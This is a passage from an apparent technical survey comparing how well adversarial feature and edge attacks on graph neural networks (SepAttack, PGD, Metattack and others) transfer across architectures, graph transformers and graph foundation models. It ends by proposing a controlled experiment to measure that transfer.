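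In a network that takes the maximum over neighbours, the features determine which nodes affect the results. If nodes 1 to 5 have word counts of 4, 0, 2, 6 and 2, node 4's count determines the new values of nodes 1, 4 and 5, and node 1's count determines those of nodes 2 and 3. Small changes at the other three nodes have no effect, but raising node 2's count from 0 to 10 would change the results at nodes 1 and 2.

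Some networks treat a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. If such a network gives 90% of the weight to the node itself and divides the rest evenly among its neighbours, the totals are 1.15, 0.93, 0.93, 1.03 and 0.95. The nodes keep the same order, but node 1 has only 23% more influence than node 2, compared with 111% more under plain averaging.

In a graph transformer, every node can attend to every other node, whether or not they share a link. If attention were spread evenly, each node would have a total influence of 1 and the links would not matter. Real graph transformers learn where to attend and usually receive extra inputs that describe each node's position in the graph. The links therefore still matter, but not through weights that an attacker can calculate in advance.

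### SepAttack on four other architectures

Mafi and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer for a gradient-free attack. They calculated SepAttack's feature changes from a trained two-layer GCN and applied the same changes to GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. They measured transfer as a ratio, the new victim's accuracy loss divided by the source GCN's. The total budget was $\sqrt{\gamma} = 10$, as in their main experiments.

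On the two graphs with continuous features, transfer was almost perfect, with ratios of 97.5–101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5–103.8% on Pubmed. On Cora-ML, the source GCN lost 57.4 points, and the four other networks lost between 56.0 and 58.3.

The separation principle predicts good transfer because the graph part of the attack is the same for every victim. However, the two gradient attacks, PGD-40 and FGM, also came within six points of a perfect ratio on both graphs, so good transfer in this test doesn't require SepAttack's formula.

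PGD-40 also did more damage in absolute terms, which the ratio doesn't show because it only compares an attack's damage on other models with its damage on its source. The source GCN lost 76.2 points on Cora-ML, so even at a ratio of 94% another victim would lose about 72, well above SepAttack's maximum of 58.3. On Pubmed the corresponding figures are about 60 points for PGD-40 and at most 45 for SepAttack.

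The large budget may also have raised the ratios. SepAttack left the source GCN with 28.1% accuracy on Cora-ML and 42.4% on Pubmed. A change strong enough to push nearly every paper into one class would leave all the architectures with about the same accuracy, however differently they process the graph. Tests at smaller budgets would show whether the ratios stay near-perfect when the victim models still make useful predictions.

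Transfer was much weaker on binary features. The table gives the transfer ratio in per cent and, in brackets, the approximate number of points lost, which is the ratio multiplied by the source's average loss.

| Graph and attack | Source GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SepAttack | (17.2) | 50 (8.6) | 27 (4.6) | 52 (8.9) | 73 (12.6) |
| Cora, PGD-40 | (23.0) | 79 (18.2) | 75 (17.3) | 76 (17.5) | 92 (21.2) |
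| Cora, FGM | (16.0) | 77 (12.3) | 70 (11.2) | 70 (11.2) | 91 (14.6) |
| Citeseer, SepAttack | (12.5) | 22 (2.8) | 31 (3.9) | 20 (2.5) | 43 (5.4) |
| Citeseer, PGD-40 | (24.1) | 66 (15.9) | 77 (18.6) | 64 (15.4) | 88 (21.2) |
| Citeseer, FGM | (18.1) | 63 (11.4) | 75 (13.6) | 57 (10.3) | 86 (15.6) |

The paper's main text gives SepAttack's range as 21–69%, but the appendix table these figures come from shows 20–73%. The highest ratio, for JKNet on Cora, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 38 points over five seeds.

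On Cora, SepAttack reduced the source GCN's accuracy slightly more than FGM did, but it reduced the accuracy of each of the other four architectures less. An attacker who chose between the two by testing them on a GCN would therefore have picked SepAttack, even though it transferred worse.

### Which part of the attack transfers

Mafi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of graph to $w_1$, the feature direction that comes from the trained weights. They argue that architectures share this direction on continuous features but not on binary ones. To test how much each part of SepAttack contributes, they replaced one part at a time with a random vector and attacked the GCN again. The table gives the points of accuracy lost.

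| Graph | Real graph part, random features | Random graph part, real $w_1$ | Both real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0 | 1.5 | 17.2 |
| Citeseer | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Cora-ML | 0.1 | 11.2 | 57.4 |
| Pubmed | 0.1 | 11.1 | 43.7 |

The graph part does almost no damage without a suitable feature direction, partly because a random direction is a very poor choice. Cora has 1,433 features and seven classes, so the combined weight matrix responds to at most seven independent directions. Those directions contain, on average, about 0.5% of a random vector's squared length.

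Randomising the graph part is also a harsh test, because it gives different nodes opposite signs. If every node's count in the five-node graph rises by 1, plain averaging raises every node's average by 1. If the counts at nodes 2 and 4 fall by 1 instead, the five averages change by 0, 0, 1, 0.33 and 0. Each count still changes by 1, but the opposite signs cancel most of the damage.

The test with equal changes at every node avoids this cancellation, and there the square-root-of-degree rule made a difference of only 3–10 points. Much of the graph part's contribution therefore comes from moving all the nodes in the same direction, which an attacker can do without knowing their degrees. The hard part is still obtaining the feature direction.

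A shared $w_1$ would explain the transfer results, but the published evidence for it is indirect because the paper infers the sharing from how well the attack transfers. Mafi and colleagues add that gradient attacks partly avoid the problem because they choose a new direction at each step. But every step uses the source GCN, and the other victim models receive only the finished changes, so the extra steps can't adapt the attack to them.

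A more likely advantage of the gradient attacks is that they use the labels and can push different papers in different directions, whereas SepAttack depends on a single direction for the whole graph. If two directions are almost equally strong in a GCN, retraining it could change which one is stronger. SepAttack might then also transfer poorly between two GCNs on Cora and Citeseer. Attacking a second GCN with different starting weights would have tested this, but the published comparison covers only the four other architectures.

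### Edge attacks on different message-passing networks

Going from a GCN to an SGC comes closest to a minimal change of architecture, because it removes only the nonlinear steps. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) reports results for four gradient-based edge attacks that use a GCN as the source. On Cora, they reduced the GCN's accuracy to 71%, 73%, 63% and 65%, and the SGC's to 73%, 76%, 66% and 67%. If both models started at the GCN's clean accuracy of 84%, the transfer ratios (the SGC's loss of accuracy divided by the GCN's) would be between 73% and 89%.

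Attention seems to make a larger difference. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports accuracy on Cora-ML after edge attacks transferred from surrogate models. The MLP in the table is a network that ignores the graph's links.

| Model | Clean | 5% of edges | 20% of edges | 40% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 76.0 | 62.1 | 49.8 |
| APPNP | 86.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 53.0 |
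| GAT | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.5 | 61.4 |
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

At the largest budget, APPNP lost about 95% as many points as the GCN, and the GAT lost about 63% as many. APPNP's similar loss is expected because it uses the same edge weights as the GCN. The GAT may have lost less by giving little weight to added neighbours that looked out of place. But at the 40% budget it did worse than the MLP, which doesn't use the graph, so using the graph had become a disadvantage under the transferred attack.

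*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* also reports that attacks built on its own robust model work well against other robust models but poorly against undefended ones. The best source model for a transferred attack therefore depends on whether the victim is defended.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, moved attacks between several architectures. They used Metattack, which follows gradients through the training of a surrogate, and changed 5% of the edges before the victims trained. Their measure, the adversarial transferability rate, compares a transferred attack with one built for the victim:

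$$\mathrm{ATR} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the victim's accuracy after each attack, so a lower rate means better transfer. The rate can make a weak attack look strong. If a victim's accuracy falls from 70% to 60% under an attack built for it and to 63% under a transferred one, the rate is only 0.05, although the transferred attack causes a 30% smaller drop in accuracy.

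Attacks built on a GAT transferred best, while those built on most other architectures transferred weakly. Attacks built on other models easily harmed GCNs but were least effective against GATs and APPNP. Transfer is therefore not symmetric, and an architecture such as GAT can be both a good source and a resistant target.

Wu, Cui and colleagues also attacked each architecture with Metattack at several budgets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the attack changed 10% of the edges, calculated from the reported accuracies.

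| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 9.0 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 26.1 |
| SGC | 12.1 | 11.9 | −1.2 | 22.6 |
| GAT | 10.8 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 21.2 |
| APPNP | 10.2 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 5.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| GIN | 9.7 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| ChebNet | 6.6 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

No architecture is consistently the most fragile. ChebNet loses the least accuracy on Citeseer and the most on Pubmed, where SGC improves slightly. GraphSAGE loses fewer points on Cora than any other model Wu, Cui and colleagues tested, although they classify it as highly vulnerable. Its accuracy after the attack is low mainly because it was low before. GIN's small loss on Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together, is weak evidence of robustness because the model started with an accuracy of 29.6%.

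Their Nettack results on Pubmed are harder to explain. With two edge changes per target, the GCN kept only 28.3% accuracy while the SGC kept 74.6%. Nettack's surrogate is a linear GCN, which is almost the same model as an SGC, so we would expect the SGC to lose at least as much accuracy. Differences in training or in the choice of targets could explain the gap, so it is risky to attribute it to architecture.

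### Depth

Wu, Cui and colleagues tested GCNs of two, three and four layers and found that attacks built on shallower networks transferred well to deeper ones, but not the other way round. The attacks transferred from shallower networks even did more damage than attacks built on the deeper victim itself. Metattack therefore doesn't always find the best attack on its source network. Its gradients probably become less useful for finding attacks as the source gets deeper.

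GF-Attack showed the opposite tendency on Citeseer, where its five-layer version usually did best. It doesn't differentiate through a deep network's training, so depth doesn't cause it the same difficulty. In both cases, an attacker could guess the wrong number of layers and still do damage.

### Networks designed for heterophily

A stronger test would use victims that don't simply smooth features. H2GCN keeps a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours, GPR-GNN learns a weight, possibly negative, for each propagation step, and LINKX processes links and features separately before combining them. Mafi and colleagues name all three as targets for future work. They attacked heterophilous web-page graphs, but the victim was still a two-layer GCN, so those experiments changed the data but not the architecture.

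There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble for SepAttack. Some filters suited to heterophily subtract what a node receives from its neighbours instead of adding it. The simplest such filter is $I - \hat{A}$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with self-loops. SepAttack's graph part $v$, whose entries are proportional to the square roots of the degrees, satisfies $\hat{A}v = v$. It follows that

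$$(I - \hat{A})\,v = v - v = 0$$

The filter removes the attack completely. The best attack on this filter would use the lowest-eigenvalue pattern, which varies sharply between neighbours.

Real heterophily-aware networks usually combine several filters, so some of SepAttack's change would probably pass through them. Still, the calculation shows that SepAttack's graph part, which is optimal for networks that smooth, can be useless against networks that do the reverse. Random-walk scores could also mislead an attacker here, because they count every path as a positive contribution, but the victim network may subtract some paths.

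### Graph transformers

In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) designed what they describe as the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers, attacks built specifically for these models. They changed edges in node and graph classification tasks, and injected nodes in graph classification tasks. Using the attacks in adversarial training made the models substantially more robust.

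These attacks are gradient-based and use the transformer itself, so they don't test whether an attack built for message passing also works on transformers. Mafi and colleagues leave extending SepAttack to graph transformers as an open problem. Neither paper tests a gradient-free attack on a graph transformer.

Some evidence on transfer from a GCN to a transformer comes from work on graph foundation models, which are trained once and then used on many graphs. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six of these models after training. One of them, OpenGraph, turns the graph into a list of numbers for each node, called a token, and passes the tokens to a transformer. The table shows the percentage of OpenGraph's original accuracy that each attack removed by changing 20% of the edges. Metattack and PGD used a two-layer GCN to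 choose which edges to change, while the spectral attack targeted the step that produces OpenGraph's tokens.

| Graph | Metattack from GCN | PGD from GCN | Spectral attack | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 23.1 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Citeseer | 26.0 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| Pubmed | – | 63.2 | 30.4 | 5.9 |

The attacks from the GCN transferred clearly better than random edge changes, and did more damage than the attack aimed at OpenGraph's own input step. On Cora, the spectral attack did less than random changes. (The main text reports a loss of 15% for a spectral attack at half this budget, where the comparison table gives at most 6.5%. The figures may refer to different versions of the attack.)

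However, OpenGraph still uses some message passing. It builds its tokens from a singular value decomposition of the normalised adjacency matrix $\bar{A}$, which extracts the matrix's strongest patterns. It then multiplies the result by $\bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \cdots + \bar{A}^L$. This sum is a graph filter, much like the ones GF-Attack targets, so the transformer receives features that have already spread along the links. A GCN-based attack could succeed by disturbing this step without exploiting attention.

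A separate experiment by Kumar and Mishra supports this reading. They changed the tokens directly and measured how large a change, relative to the tokens' size, made accuracy collapse. OpenGraph's accuracy collapsed at 0.12, compared with 0.48–0.70 on the equivalent measure for plain GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models. Simpler classifiers trained on OpenGraph's tokens collapsed at 0.04 and 0.09, so its unusual fragility comes from the tokens rather than the transformer that processes them.

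### Attacking a representation that many graphs share

Each foundation model also converts graphs from different fields into a single shared representation before making predictions, which ordinary GNNs don't do. Kumar and Mishra argue that this creates a shared weakness, since one kind of change to the representation could affect every field.

Their main attack uses gradients, much as PGD does. When it could alter only real inputs such as features, edges or text, the largest accuracy losses were 98% on GraphAny, 69% on ZeroG, 63% on OFA, 47% on AnyGraph and 30% on OpenGraph. The sixth model, GFT, has no comparable result because the attack changed GFT's internal representation instead.

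The GraphAny results include the three web-page graphs on which Mafi and colleagues tested SepAttack. Feature changes removed 71% of the model's accuracy on Cornell, 64% on Wisconsin and 43% on Texas. GraphAny isn't an ordinary GCN, since it combines several linear networks with exact solutions. Other kinds of model can therefore also be fragile on heterophilous graphs, at least when the attacker has gradients.

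A gradient-free variant of the attack uses only ZeroG's output scores to search for a harmful change to each node's text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the node's text. It was 73–83% as successful as the gradient version, using an average of 237–343 queries per node. But it changes the embedding directly, without finding a text that would produce it. The realistic text attack, which replaces words in the class descriptions, uses gradients to choose the words.

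Transfer between foundation models was weak, and it provides an extreme case of a misleading ratio. Kumar and Mishra chose edges on AnyGraph and applied the same changes to OpenGraph, then repeated the test in the other direction. On Cora, with 20% of the edges changed, the results were:

| Source and victim | Loss on source (%) | Loss on victim (%) | Random changes (%) | Transfer ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
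| AnyGraph to OpenGraph | 34.3 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 25 |
| OpenGraph to AnyGraph | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 109 |

The attack with the 109% ratio did less damage than the one with the 25% ratio because it had hardly worked on its source model. The two losses are not strictly comparable, since AnyGraph predicts links and OpenGraph classifies nodes, but a ratio would hide the difference between them anyway.

The same paper also tests whether an attack transfers between datasets when the model stays fixed. The attacker uses Cora to design a single change to the shared text representation, then applies it to the papers in Pubmed. When the change could point in any direction, it removed 76% of accuracy on Cora but only 6% on Pubmed, no better than a random change. Restricting it to the sixteen strongest shared directions reduced the loss on Cora to 51% but raised the loss on Pubmed to 22%.

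### What changed in each test

Researchers use "transfer" for several kinds of change between source and victim. The table sorts one result from each of six studies by what changed. The results use different measures and budgets, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| What changed | Study | Gradients in the attack | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed depth | Ma and colleagues | Only for the feature change | Walks of three to seven steps, seven-layer JKNet, Cora | Accuracy stays between 52.1% and 54.3% |
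| Nonlinear steps | *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* | Yes | GCN to SGC, Cora | Accuracy 2–3 points higher on the SGC |
| Aggregation rule | Kohli and Sikdar | No | GraphSAGE with a mean or a sum, Cora | Loss rises from 3.1 to 49.3 points |
| Model family, feature attack | Mafi and colleagues | No | GCN to GraphSAGE, Cora | Loss falls from 17.2 to about 4.6 points |
| Model family, edge attack | Wu, Cui and colleagues | Yes | GAT as source, several victims, Cora | Best transfer of the sources tested |
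| Data | Kumar and Mishra | Yes | Cora to Pubmed, shared directions | Relative loss falls from 51% to 22% |

An attack seems to lose little when it assumes the wrong depth or leaves out the nonlinear steps, but the victim's aggregation rule can matter a great deal, even within a single named architecture. Two GraphSAGE models with different aggregation rules can differ more in vulnerability than a GCN and an SGC do, so a list of the models tested doesn't reliably show how varied they were.

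Changing the dataset can make an attack stop working, as it did between Cora and Pubmed, and can also change how well attacks transfer between architectures. SepAttack's ratio for GraphSAGE is about 100% on Cora-ML and 27% on Cora, with the same source, victim and budget. The two tests differ in the type of features and in how strongly the attack affects its source, and the published results don't separate the effects of these two differences.

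### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out what limits transfer, researchers would need to start from one GCN and change the victim one step at a time, keeping the graph, features, labels and data split fixed:

1. Retrain the same GCN from different starting weights.
2. Add layers.
3. Replace the GCN's edge weights with a mean, a sum, a maximum and learned attention, in turn.
4. Separate each node's own features from those of its neighbours, and allow negative weights.
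5. Replace message passing with a transformer that receives no features already smoothed along the links.

The test would run the same finished attacks on every victim model, with at least one attack from each of the main gradient-free approaches. Feature attacks and edge attacks would need separate comparisons because their budgets differ. Each comparison would also include a random attack and a gradient attack built on the victim itself. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark could be a starting point.

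The budgets should be small enough that the source keeps a reasonable level of accuracy. Instead of a transfer ratio, the researchers could then report

$$\frac{\text{loss from transferred attack} - \text{loss from random attack}}{\text{loss from the victim's own gradient attack} - \text{loss from random attack}}$$

Suppose a transferred attack lowers accuracy by 12 points on both the source model and the new victim. On the victim, a random attack lowers accuracy by 10 points, and a gradient attack built on that victim lowers it by 30. The transfer ratio is 100%, but this score is only 10%, because the transferred attack beats the random one by 2 points while the gradient attack beats it by 20.

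If the score fell sharply at step 1, that would mean the attack depends on one particular set of trained weights, and that architecture is not the main obstacle to transfer. If the score held until step 3 or 4 and then fell, the attack would depend on how the victim model combines neighbours. A score that was still high at step 5, on both homophilous and heterophilous graphs and with both binary and continuous features, would be strong evidence that the attack is architecture-agnostic.
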